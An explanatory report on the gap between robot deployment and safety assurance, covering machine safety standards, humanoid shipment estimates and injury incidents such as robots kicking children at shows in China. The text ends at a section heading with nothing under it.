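# The gap between robot deployment and safety assurance

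## What is an embodied system, and what does it take to assure one?

An embodied system is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically under computer control. Examples include factory robot arms, humanoid robots and driverless cars. A chatbot is not one, because its output moves nothing by itself. Embodied systems have mass and speed, so their mistakes can injure people. People who work near them or regulate them therefore want assurance, meaning the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have spent decades working out how to produce that evidence for factory robots. It is much less clear that their methods cover newer machines that balance on legs or run on software that learned its movements from data.

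"Robot" is a narrower term than "embodied system". The International Organization for Standardization's robotics vocabulary (ISO, 2021) defines a robot as a powered, programmed mechanism that has some autonomy and travels, handles objects or positions them. Autonomy here means only that the machine can do its task from its own sensing, without a person stepping in, so a robot doesn't have to be intelligent.

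### The machines

The classic industrial robot is an arm made of rigid links and powered joints, with a tool such as a gripper or welding torch at the end. It usually works behind a fence and stops if someone opens the gate. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual that the US workplace safety regulator wrote for its inspectors, describes the arm's movements as predictable as long as the workpiece and surroundings stay the same. It also warns that many programs contain movements that happen only rarely, which can surprise a worker who thinks they know the machine.

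A collaborative arm shares its space with people. It may slow down and then stop as a worker approaches, or move only while the worker guides it by hand and holds down a control. Another approach allows contact but limits its force and pressure so that a bump does not injure anyone. "Collaborative" describes the whole job and not just the arm, because even a gentle arm can injure someone if it is holding a knife. OSHA warns that even robots able to lift only three kilograms can be used in very dangerous applications.

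Wheeled mobile robots carry goods around warehouses and factories, steering past obstacles. Some have an arm on top. On a level floor, a wheeled robot that loses power generally stands still.

Legged robots walk on two or more legs. The draft vocabulary that ISO (2025) circulated for comment defines a humanoid as a robot that has a body, head and limbs and both looks and moves like a human. A note to the definition includes travelling on the lower limbs as part of moving, so a human-shaped torso on a wheeled base fits it awkwardly. Many legged robots are dynamically stable, meaning that they need power and active control to stay upright, so cutting the power makes them fall over.

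Driverless cars are embodied systems because they sense and act, as other robots do. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace*, an overview from the US government's occupational safety research institute, lists autonomous vehicles among professional service robots. But a car is far heavier and faster than most robots, and it moves among pedestrians who have had no training and never agreed to be near it.

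### Programmed and learned controllers

Suppose an arm has to take mugs out of a dishwasher rack and put them on a shelf.

In the programmed version, a technician uses a teach pendant, a handheld control unit, to drive the arm slowly to a point just above the first mug. The technician saves that position, lowers the gripper, saves again, and carries on to the shelf. The result is a list of instructions: go to this point, close the gripper, go to that point, open it. An engineer can read the list and work out everywhere the arm will go. But if someone loads the rack with the mugs ten centimetres to the left, the gripper closes on air, or on a handle. A camera can help, but someone still has to write the rule that shifts every saved point by the measured offset.

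To train the learned version, a person remotely steers the arm through the same chore many times, with the mugs in different places. Each recording pairs camera images with the person's movements. A training program then adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until, given an image, the network outputs a movement close to the person's. (Some controllers learn by trial and error instead, usually in simulation, with a score for success.) In use, the network receives new images several times a second and outputs the next small movement each time. The arm can probably handle mugs placed ten centimetres to the left. It may or may not handle an upside-down glass bowl, and an engineer can't find out by reading the code. A vision-language-action model is a learned controller like this one that also takes an instruction, such as "put the mugs away".

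The type of machine doesn't determine whether its control is learned or programmed. A fenced arm can run a learned controller, and a humanoid can play back a programmed routine. Many systems combine the two. For example, a learned component might choose where to grip while ordinary code moves the arm there.

### Hazard, risk and the words for evidence

The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. A swinging robot arm is a hazard even in an empty building, but its risk depends on how often people come within reach and how severely it would injure them. A fence around the arm lowers the risk without changing the hazard.

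A safety function is a part of the system meant to prevent harm, for instance by stopping the robot when a person comes near. According to the German machine safety guide *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025), the safety-related parts of a machine's control system are usually much smaller than the parts that do only ordinary work.

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification fits the real use. An example from IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, illustrates the difference, though IFA uses it for another purpose. A light curtain is a row of light beams that triggers a stop when something interrupts it. It is the wrong protection for a machine that can throw debris, because debris flies straight through the beams. The curtain could pass every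 verification test, stopping the machine on time whenever a hand broke a beam, and the design would still fail validation.

A standard is a document setting out requirements that a committee of specialists has agreed on. Unlike a law, it is not binding on its own, so OSHA lists its regulations separately from the industry's consensus standards. A standard can still have legal effect. Under European machinery law, IFA explains, if a manufacturer follows an officially listed standard, its machine is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

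A certificate is a statement, often from an independent body, that a particular product or function meets a particular standard. Its scope is easy to overestimate. A certificate for a light curtain, for example, does not cover whether someone mounted it too close to the robot arm. Safety also depends on the installation, so OSHA advises a separate risk assessment for each one, even where two look identical. One robot may stand beside a wall that a person could be crushed against, and the other beside a walkway.

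### One safety function from start to finish

In one example, a robot arm moves metal parts into a press. A fence surrounds it, with one opening where a worker reaches in about three times an hour to clear scrap. A light curtain covers the opening.

The designer first lists the hazards as if no protection existed yet. The obvious one is the arm crushing the worker against the press. The best remedy would be to remove the hazard by changing the design, but a much slower or weaker arm couldn't do this job, so the cell needs a safety function that stops the arm when something breaks a beam.

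That sentence is too vague to build from. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary by the accident insurers' umbrella body of changes to the main standard for safety-related machine controls, lists what designers must now specify, including the triggering event, the required reaction, the permitted response time, what happens after a fault, and the conditions for restarting. The response time determines where the curtain goes. If the arm takes a quarter of a second to stop, a hand moving at two metres a second travels half a metre in that time, so the curtain has to stand further out than that. Restart conditions matter just as much. In one accident that OSHA describes, a service worker wiped a dirty reflector on a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled the robot to continue, and the robot struck the worker.

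Next comes the question of how reliable the stop has to be. This is the business of functional safety, the engineering discipline that limits how often safety functions fail dangerously. The standard, ISO 13849-1, grades reliability in five performance levels from a to e, and the risk assessment sets the required one through three judgements:

- **Severity.** Crushing counts as serious. As a guide, Hauke and colleagues put the line at an injury that keeps someone off work for more than two days.
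- **Exposure.** Reaching in more often than once every 15 minutes counts as frequent. Three brief visits an hour fall below that, provided they add up to no more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time.
- **Avoidance.** This arm moves faster than a metre a second, which leaves too little time to get out of the way.

Serious injury, infrequent exposure and almost no chance of avoidance lead to level d. IFA gives the example of a guillotine for cutting stacks of paper, which requires level e because the operator's hands go under the blade in every cycle. These ratings are judgements, and ISO (2023) says in the standard's introduction that any method of estimating risk will give varying results because its criteria are subjective. An assessor who expected the scrap to need clearing every ten minutes would also assign level e to the press cell.

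Each level corresponds to a range of average dangerous failures per hour, which Hauke and colleagues reproduce from the 2023 edition:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to under 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to under 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours |
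| e | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours |

Level d therefore means between one dangerous failure every ten million hours and one every million hours. A million hours is about 114 years of non-stop running, but a thousand such cells running day and night would have roughly one to nine dangerous failures a year. A dangerous failure means that the arm would not stop if someone broke a beam. A person gets hurt only if they reach in before anybody has found the fault.

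To show that the cell reaches level d, the designer adds up the failure rates of the curtain that detects the hand, the logic unit that processes the signal, and the switching element that cuts power to the motors. With invented but plausible figures of 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the curtain, 1 × 10⁻⁸ for the logic unit and 3 × 10⁻⁷ for the switching element, the total is 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the band for level d.

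The calculated failure rate of a safety function depends on how the designer words the function. Hauke and colleagues describe a guard door that halts five drives at once. Adding the failure rates of all five can push the total past the permitted rate, even if only two of the drives could hurt a person standing at the door. They recommend counting only those two. This is sound engineering, but it means that a performance level applies to a precisely worded function and not to the machine as a whole.

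The arithmetic covers only part of the job, because a software mistake, which every copy of the product shares, does not have a failure rate in the same sense as random wear in components. So the standard also sets requirements for writing and testing safety software, and for design errors and environmental conditions. Somebody then has to interrupt the beams, time the stop, check how the system behaves with a fault, and record the results. After handover, OSHA expects the employer to keep checking the stopping performance and safety distances, and to make sure nobody has altered the safety settings.

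Nothing in that chain depended on how the arm chooses its movements, so the calculation gives the same result for a learned controller behind the same fence, with the same top speed and stopping time. That is a strength of the method, but it requires that a broken beam be a good enough sign that a person is there, and that the machine be safe without power. A public road has no opening to put a light curtain across, and detecting a pedestrian requires learned software, for which, DGUV notes, the software section of the 2023 edition contains no specific requirements. A draft companion standard from ISO (2025) also excludes cutting the power as a safety principle wherever losing energy creates a hazard, as it can with a robot that falls.

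### What would it mean for deployment to outpace assurance?

People often say that robots are spreading faster than anyone can show them to be safe. Taken literally, this compares the growth in hours people spend near robots with the growth in the number of those hours for which adequate safety evidence exists. If the share of hours without such evidence is growing, deployment is outpacing assurance. "Adequate evidence" has no unit, so nobody can simply plot the two curves, but three rougher tests are possible.

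**Robots work near people before a standard for them exists.** This claim depends on what counts as a standard "for them". ISO distinguishes general standards, which apply across many kinds of machinery, from standards with detailed requirements for a particular kind of machine. ISO 13849-1 is a general standard. According to its introduction, most of its content is based on stationary factory machines, though it doesn't exclude others. A humanoid maker can therefore use it and still have no document that deals with falling over. A missing standard doesn't prove danger, since a careful company can build its own safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. But without a standard, outsiders have no agreed criteria to check that argument against.

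**Exposure is too small to support the safety claims made.** Exposure means the hours, miles or tasks over which someone counts incidents. A maker might claim that its robot causes no more than one injury per million hours, after the robot has worked for 10,000 hours without hurting anyone. Even if the true rate were ten per million hours, the robot would have had about a 90 per cent chance of that clean record, so the record is hardly any evidence for the claim. Light curtains partly avoid this problem because engineers can calculate their reliability from component data, without waiting for accidents in each new cell. A newly trained controller has no comparable parts with known failure rates, so evidence of its safety has to come much more from operating experience.

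**Incidents are not recorded well enough to calculate a rate.** A rate requires a count of incidents and a measure of exposure, and either can be missing. An injury report may omit the type of robot, or that a robot was involved at all. A company may log every hour its robots run but keep no record of near misses. Counts also depend on what qualifies as an incident. A humanoid that falls in an empty aisle hurts nobody, but the fall is relevant to estimating the danger to bystanders. NIOSH describes a knowledge gap about how people and robots interact at work, and says the risks of working close to robots may not yet be fully understood.

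A type of robot may pass some of these tests and fail others, so fenced arms, driverless cars and humanoids each need a separate assessment. One machine could have a mature standard but poor data on injuries, which would leave its safety plausible but unmeasured. Another could have detailed records but too few miles to support any conclusion about rare deaths.

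## How fast are robots being deployed, and how close to people?

Factory arms have the best statistics of any robots. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, reports in its press release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that factories had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier and over twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 11 per cent more than in 2024.

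Nearly all of that growth in installations happened in China, where factories installed 354,000 robots in 2025, almost 60,000 more than the year before. The world total rose by about the same amount, from 542,000. Installations outside China barely changed in total, with rises of 12 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in India but falls of 19 per cent in Japan and 8 per cent in Germany. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations worldwide in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

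It is harder to tell how close people get to these arms. In November the International Federation of Robotics (2026) reported 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every 66. South Korea has one for every nine employees. But the federation uses ISO's definition, which covers any reprogrammable, multipurpose arm with three or more axes, so a welding arm behind a locked gate counts the same as a collaborative arm that hands parts to a worker. A 9 per cent rise in the number of arms could therefore mean 9 per cent more contact with people, or hardly any more.

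Professional service robots, which businesses use for jobs such as delivery, guiding visitors and cleaning floors, are more likely than factory robots to move among the public. Companies bought almost 250,000 of them in 2025, up 24 per cent, according to the federation's announcement, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). Transport and logistics accounted for 117,500, or 47 per cent. Hospitality came second, mostly with robots that guide people, give information in public places or let someone attend remotely, and cleaning came third. These figures cover one year's sales, so they can't be added to the 5 million factory robots in use. Most of the public's contact with working robots is probably with wheeled machines like these rather than humanoids.

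### Counting humanoids

Humanoids are far fewer, but their numbers are growing much faster. Market research firms' estimates for 2025 run from about 13,000 to more than 20,000, partly because the firms counted different things. Omdia estimated about 13,000 shipments (TechNode, 2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* counts robots installed, and IDC (2026) gives more than 18,000 shipped. Marco Wang, writing about Interact Analysis's latest report, gives more than 20,000 produced, up from fewer than 2,000 in 2024. The robotics federation counted only about 7,000 because it included only full-size humanoids, taller than 140 centimetres, meant for professional work other than research and entertainment. That count is useful for thinking about injuries, since a tall robot generally does more harm than a small one when it falls on somebody.

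Published figures vary even for a single maker. In early January, TechNode reported Omdia's figure of 4,200 robots in 2025 for Unitree, one of the two largest Chinese makers. Two weeks later, CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported Unitree's own figure of more than 5,500. By June, Fortune (2026) was citing an Omdia figure of more than 5,000.

The estimates for the first half of 2026 are no closer together. Smart Analytics Global's estimates come from TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026), and IDC's come from Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research published its own in August 2026. The column for other makers in this table shows the total minus the two leaders' figures.

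| Humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 | AgiBot | Unitree | Other makers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | 9,700 | over 7,000 | about 5,300 | over 22,000 |
| IDC | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | about 11,400 | nearly 25,000 |

IDC reports the highest total but the lowest figure for Unitree. It counts about twice as many robots from smaller makers as the other firms do, so it evidently includes machines that they leave out or haven't found. Differences in what counts as a humanoid may explain some of this. Counterpoint's list includes Galbot, whose range has a two-armed robot on wheels. Separate totals for legged and wheeled robots would help in assessing the risk of falls. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a still higher figure from a Chinese industry alliance, which puts shipments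 from Chinese makers alone at over 30,000.

All three research firms report very fast growth, with first-half totals between 3.7 and 5.3 times those of a year earlier. Growth has continued since then. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the year so far, according to ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026), a Russian news agency report. The third-quarter figure is about the same as Counterpoint's count for all of 2025.

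Short-term forecasts have mostly been too low. Morgan Stanley began 2026 forecasting 14,000 humanoid shipments in China that year, then raised its forecast to 28,000 and, by the end of June, to 50,000, according to a news item from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Counterpoint's August forecast of more than 50,000 shipments worldwide will now be met if only 12,000 ship in the last quarter.

The forecasts for 2030 deserve less trust. Smart Analytics Global expects 500,000 shipments. IDC expects more than 750,000, nearly as many as the industrial robots that the federation expects factories to install in 2029. But Smart Analytics Global's founder, Linda Sui, expects growing pressure from 2027 on makers that expanded capacity before they had proof of demand. Predictions about which industries will use the robots look less reliable than predictions about volume. Counterpoint Research forecast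 that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72 per cent of installations in 2027, but manufacturing and warehousing together took 18 per cent in the first half of 2026.

### What the humanoids are doing

The research firms seem to disagree about how humanoids are being used. Smart Analytics Global classes more than 70 per cent of first-half shipments as industrial and commercial, up from about 50 per cent a year earlier, and TechRepublic takes that as a sign that humanoids are starting to do paid work. Counterpoint puts more than 60 per cent of shipments for the same six months in entertainment, performance, research and data production. (Data production usually means recording training material for learned controllers.) It puts about 19 per cent in service and guidance, 13 per cent in manufacturing and 5 per cent in warehousing. IDC's breakdown is closer to Counterpoint's.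 Koetsier gives about 69 per cent for labs, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8 per cent a year earlier.

Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global may well be describing the same robots. Counterpoint's shares for service, manufacturing and warehousing add up to 37 per cent. To get to 70 per cent, Smart Analytics Global would have to count as commercial a little over half of the robots Counterpoint puts under entertainment, research and data. This is plausible, because Counterpoint says that AgiBot's X2 series is common in China's rental market for performances. A robot rented out to dance at a shop opening could be classed as entertainment because of what it does, or as commercial because a business pays for it.

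Neither label is much help in estimating risk, because neither shows who comes within reach of the robot, how often, or whether they know what it might do. An engineer in a lab knows that the robot may fall over but may spend hours right beside it. Shoppers watching a dancing robot don't know how far it can kick, and some of them are children. But the show may last only ten minutes, and a rope may keep them back. A factory humanoid runs for much longer, possibly in an enclosure that nobody enters while it is moving. So the 70 per cent would be fairly reassuring if it were mostly factory work behind barriers, and rather worrying if it were mostly shops and events.

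Parks, shops and other public places seem to have accounted for most of the third-quarter increase in shipments, according to *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), an item on Counterpoint's data from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. UBTech, another Chinese maker, shipped about 3,200 robots that quarter, up from about 1,000 in the whole first half, and its share of shipments rose from 4.4 to 19.8 per cent. But in August Counterpoint described UBTech's customers as concentrated in car and electronics manufacturing. Unless the company has since found many buyers in shops and parks, a good part of the increase must have gone to factories.

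### From shipments to hours near people

A robot that has been shipped may not be in use. According to Wang, only about 10 per cent of the humanoids produced in 2025, or roughly 2,000 machines, went into real-world applications, and most of those projects were still small trials at the end of the year. One likely reason is that the robots are still of limited use. MERICS's *UBTech*, a comment from a German institute that studies China, reports that UBTech said in January 2026 that its newest factory humanoids were at most half as efficient as human workers. It adds that the company's partnerships with large technology companies had not gone beyond pilots and concept tests.

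A robot in commercial use may never work beside people. Digit, a two-legged humanoid made by the American company Agility Robotics, moves containers in warehouses and factories. It has logged 65,000 operating hours at nine customer sites, about as many hours as 31 full-time employees work in a year. All of those hours were behind barriers, which are part of Digit's safety design. They are useful evidence of whether Digit can do the job and how often it breaks down, but very little evidence of how safely it would share a floor with people, because the barriers kept people away while it worked.

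The quantity that matters is the number of robots, times the hours each one runs, times the fraction of those hours in which somebody is within reach, which could be called contact hours. Suppose that 100 humanoids each run for 2,000 hours a year behind barriers. They build up 200,000 operating hours but no contact hours if the barriers work. Ten humanoids that each greet visitors for 500 hours a year, with someone in reach half the time, build up only 5,000 operating hours but 2,500 contact hours. These invented figures show how a small fleet can expose people to more risk than a large one. Shipment counts give only the number of robots, and Agility's figure gives operating hours. Driverless-car companies can measure this exposure better because they can count miles on public roads, where no barrier separates the car from everyone else.

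Most contact hours are probably building up in China. Chinese customers took about 78 per cent of first-half humanoid shipments by IDC's estimate and more than 85 per cent by Smart Analytics Global's. US restrictions may preserve that imbalance. TechRepublic reports that new foreign-made models of advanced robots generally can't get the radio-equipment authorisation they need for import or sale in the United States. An injury database covering only the United States or Europe would therefore miss most accidents with humanoids.

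### Humanoids in homes

Very few humanoids seem to have reached homes. Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* lists the main uses as entertainment, data production, manufacturing, services and warehousing, and the firm expects these to remain the main uses for a year or two. In its figures for the first half of 2026, at most about 3 per cent of shipments, or some 700 robots, went to anything other than these uses and research. A few household robots may be counted under entertainment or services.

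The best-known home model is NEO, made by the California-based company 1X. 1X opened orders in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month, and promised the first deliveries for 2026. If NEO had not learned a chore, its owner could book a 1X employee to control it remotely while watching through its cameras.

The shipment estimates imply an upper limit on how many NEOs could have reached customers by the middle of 2026. Smart Analytics Global estimates that makers outside China shipped fewer than 600 humanoids in the first half of the year, while IDC estimates about 1,250. Those totals include Tesla, Figure AI, Agility and every other maker outside China, so 1X must have shipped fewer, and probably far fewer.

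Remote operators make the safety records of such robots harder to interpret. If a person takes over whenever a chore gets difficult, an hour without an injury is partly due to that person and doesn't show what the learned controller would have done alone. The same problem arises outside homes. The robotics federation says that humanoids in most current applications do specialised work and often need a remote human operator. A maker that reported 10,000 injury-free hours would also have to say how many of them the robot had spent under its own control.

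Price is becoming less of an obstacle. IDC estimates that the average humanoid cost just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026, down from about $37,000 a year earlier, and Koetsier describes one that sells for $3,555. Smart Analytics Global still expects no real mass market for general-purpose household humanoids within five years. It lists reliability, accuracy in handling objects and safety among the problems that humanoid makers still have to solve. Robots for companionship and entertainment might arrive sooner, since they don't have to do housework. UBTech has already launched its UWORLD brand for companionship, education and entertainment at home, uses that could put a robot within reach of children for hours at a time.

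## What has gone wrong when robots behaved unexpectedly?

Robots can surprise people without malfunctioning. A robot may carry out its program correctly in a place where the program is dangerous, or follow a command from an operator who has misjudged a distance. US safety investigators have documented some industrial accidents in detail, but most of the evidence on humanoids comes from press coverage and video clips, and the cause is often disputed. Selected cases show how accidents happen but not how often, because robots that operate without incident rarely make the news.

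### A kick that was part of the show

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performed kung fu moves at a Children's Day event in the botanical garden of Urumqi, in north-west China. *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (Johnson, 2026) describes footage in which the robot throws a few punches, turns in a circle and kicks a boy standing nearby, who clutches his chest and doubles over. The robot then steps backwards and stands still for a few seconds. According to *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026), Chinese state media reported no serious injury, and the organisers said the boy did not need to stay in hospital.

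There is less evidence that the robot worked properly than the headlines suggest. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) has a sub-heading in which engineers call the robot's behaviour "as intended", but the article does not name or quote any engineer. *Incident 1536*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, describes the robot as only "likely" a Unitree G1 and the exact cause as unknown.

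Still, the claim is plausible. Kowal describes the routine as pre-programmed. The boy's parents alleged that staff were controlling the robot, according to the Russian state outlet RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026). TechRadar's *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* points out that robots like this one usually combine remote control with stored moves, so both could be true. Either way, the kick was probably a move someone had chosen for the show, and the robot completed it without falling over. Nobody has published what its sensors registered or whether the routine used them.

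If so, the fault lies in how the robot was used, because someone ran a kicking routine within a leg's reach of children. There was no hard barrier between them, according to *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), an article in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊. A barrier would almost certainly have prevented the injury, provided it stood further out than the robot could travel and kick. Better testing of the robot alone would not have helped much, since it could have passed every test of its kick in an empty room.

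A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches a controller and overrides it when the robot is about to break a limit. Protecting the boy with one would have been harder, because stopping the G1 halfway through a spinning kick would have left it on one leg, and the robot, which weighs more than 30 kilograms, might have fallen on him. The monitor would have had to check that the area around the robot was clear before each kick began.

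### Operators' mistakes

On 12 November 2025, a Unitree robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a science museum in Xiangyang, in central China. The fullest account is 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026). The girl's kindergarten had brought the children to the museum, and they were standing around the robot. According to her mother, who watched the security video several times, staff steered the robot closer, and it took two steps forward and spun with one leg raised. The girl had not moved. She lost four baby teeth, needed stitches, and has since had five laser treatments for the scar.

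The museum said that the operator, a contractor's employee, had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. Local authorities also blamed a misjudged distance, according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026). They said the robot was in a debugging rehearsal for an exhibit that hadn't yet opened. The family and the other parties settled in late August 2026.

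Operator error is therefore better supported here than any cause proposed for the other humanoid incidents, though the museum has an interest in blaming a contractor's employee. The family repeatedly asked for operating logs and training records, but nobody had produced any by late August. Without logs, outsiders can't tell whether the operator pressed the wrong button or intended the kick but triggered it too close to the children. If the kick was intended, the accident would be nearly the same as the one in Urumqi.

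A usage rule would have taken almost no effort to adopt. An amusement park manager, given the pseudonym Huang Nan by 中国新闻周刊, said his park bans large, fast movements while its robots interact with children. Staff move the crowd back before any big movement, and every show has a safety attendant as well as an operator. But Huang said these precautions are voluntary, and operators don't know what would count as compliant because the industry has no common standard. Operators also don't need experience, since a complete beginner can easily learn to run the robot with a handheld controller. The Xiangyang museum still puts on shows, in which its Unitree robot generally dances and makes simple gestures.

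Remote-controlled robots have injured workers too. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues) describes an accident with a demolition robot, a remote-controlled machine for breaking up concrete. The operator wore the controller at his waist. While trying to move the machine's power cable, he bumped the controller against the machine, which moved and pinned him against a wall. The machine had responded correctly to a signal he hadn't meant to send. The investigators, from a Washington State programme that studies workplace deaths and injuries, advise operators to stay out of reach until the machine is in emergency stop. A controller that works only while the operator holds down a second switch would probably also have prevented this accident, because a single bump would not have moved the machine.

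Some robots copy a person's movements directly instead of being controlled with buttons. In December 2025, a G1 kicked an engineer during a test of this kind in China, according to the OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), an AI-generated summary on the intergovernmental organisation's incident monitor. A person normally checks that nobody is in front of them before kicking the air, but the robot copies only the kick, and someone may be standing in front of it.

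### Balance controllers with no floor to push on

In July 2025 Cix Liv, of the American robot-fighting company REK, posted a video of a Unitree humanoid hanging from a crane. The robot flails its arms and legs, knocks over equipment and brings the crane down. Coverage mentions no injuries. Futurism quotes Liv's explanation that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". "Policy" is the usual term in robotics for a learned controller, and a full-body policy moves all the limbs together.

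The explanation makes mechanical sense. When a standing humanoid starts to tip forward, its controller pushes the feet against the floor, and the sensors register less tilt. When the robot is in the air, its feet have nothing to push against, so the leg swings and the body twists the other way. The sensors register a new tilt, which triggers another correction. Dynamic Business' *How a humanoid robot had a meltdown during lab testing session* describes this as a feedback loop. If a controller was trained only with the robot's feet on the ground, its output is also hard to predict when the robot is hanging.

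However, the explanation comes only from Liv, who posted the clip and asked people to make it go viral so he could pay for repairs. Futurism could not tell whether it was a publicity stunt. Reports even disagree about the robot's model, which Futurism identifies as a G1 and Dynamic Business as Unitree's much taller H1.

Another clip, from May 2025, is even weaker evidence. It appears to show an H1, 180 centimetres tall and weighing 47 kilograms, thrashing close to two people while tethered by the head to a stand. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* repeats a YouTube channel's theory that the tether disturbed the robot's balance and the controller reacted as if the robot were falling. It adds that the handlers may instead have run a program that didn't work as expected. Unitree had confirmed neither explanation.

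If Liv is right, a fairly simple runtime monitor could have prevented the REK accident by blocking the balance controller until sensors showed that the legs were carrying the robot's weight. A rule against running that controller in the air would also work, provided everyone remembered it. Engineers hang humanoids up partly so that they can't fall over, but a hanging robot can still hit anyone within reach, so the area around it needs to be clear. Cutting the power is safer than usual when a robot is hanging, because the crane holds it up.

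Robots have also thrashed after falling. Earlier in 2026 a G1 lost its balance in front of a crowd in China, and its limbs kept moving on the ground until one gave a man a bloody nose, Futurism reports. In May a robot at a school sports day in Xinjiang tripped and kept throwing kung fu kicks, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*. NDTV says the number of people nearby had confused the robot, but gives no evidence. It seems likelier that the stored routine kept running, or that the controller kept trying to correct a tilt it couldn't fix. A monitor could detect that the robot is lying down and let its joints go slack, which carries little risk once the robot has fallen.

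### Restarts and maintenance

A driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water-bottling company in Washington State in 2015. The forklift navigated with lasers and reflectors and had safety sensors to detect people or objects in its path. According to Schoonover and colleagues, the sensors detected something, and the forklift stopped and sounded an alarm. Investigators believe that a piece of plastic had torn off a pallet and stuck to the forks, and that the man bent or knelt under the raised forks to pull it away. The sensors didn't cover the area under the forks, so once the plastic was gone, they registered a clear path. The forklift started again by itself, and the forks came down on him.

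As far as the investigation shows, nothing was broken. The path ahead was clear, but the sensor system was set up as if a clear path meant that nobody was in danger. The same problem occurred in OSHA's case of the worker who wiped a dirty reflector.

The manufacturer's rules already required users to press the emergency stop before removing an obstruction. Doing so would have saved the man's life, and the investigators recommend that employers include such rules in their procedures, train workers to follow them and carry out spot checks. But the rule depends on someone remembering an extra step when the machine has already stopped and looks safe. A design that required someone to press a restart button, from a place where they could see under the forks, would depend less on memory. However, any scrap of plastic that stopped the forklift would then keep it stopped until someone walked over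 to restart it.

In February 2019, a US worker who was troubleshooting a laser went inside a machine and closed its interlocked door. A robotic arm then struck the worker and ruptured their intestines. An interlock normally stops a machine while the door is open, so closing the door from the inside removes that protection. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, which summarises an OSHA accident record, doesn't explain what set the arm moving.

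The barrier could not protect this worker, who was already inside it. The standard remedy is lockout, which requires anyone entering to shut off the power first and fit a personal padlock so that nobody else can restore it. But some faults show up only with the power on, and then the worker needs the arm to run slowly, and only while they hold down a control.

### Did the robot detect anyone?

A perception error occurs when a person is in view of a robot's sensors but the software misses them or mistakes them for something else. The forklift accident doesn't quite qualify, because the man was out of view. Perception errors are better documented in driverless-car crashes than in any of the humanoid incidents, where they are only a guess.

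The incident most likely to have been a perception failure happened at a dance show in Shaanxi province in March 2026. Video shows the robot veering towards spectators with its arms out, and it allegedly hit a boy in the face, according to Complex's *Humanoid Robot Accidentally Slaps Boy During Public Demo in China*. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) treats this as a malfunction and lists object detection among the system's tasks. But that entry is AI-generated and doesn't establish that the robot was checking for people during its dance. If it was only playing back stored movements, perception couldn't have failed, and the mistake was letting people stand so close.

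The cause of a collision in Chengdu a month earlier is also unclear. A humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its preset path during a show at a shopping centre and knocked down an elderly spectator, who suffered soft-tissue bruising, 中国新闻周刊 reports. The robot may have lost track of its own position, or an operator may have steered it badly. There was no barrier. A solid one would have helped in either case, but a rope that keeps spectators back won't necessarily stop a walking robot.

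To confirm a perception error, an investigator needs the robot's sensor data, a record of what its software detected, and the commands that followed. In June 2026 the Hong Kong legislator Wong Kam-fai asked whether the government would require developers to keep records of their algorithms' decisions, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026). The technology secretary, Sun Dong, promised to monitor the technology closely and act as necessary. Some legislators worried about a case in Macao, where an elderly woman went to hospital after a robot startled her. The report mentions no physical contact, so a log of collisions alone might not have included the incident.

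## How were robot arms made safe, and why does the method fail for legged robots?

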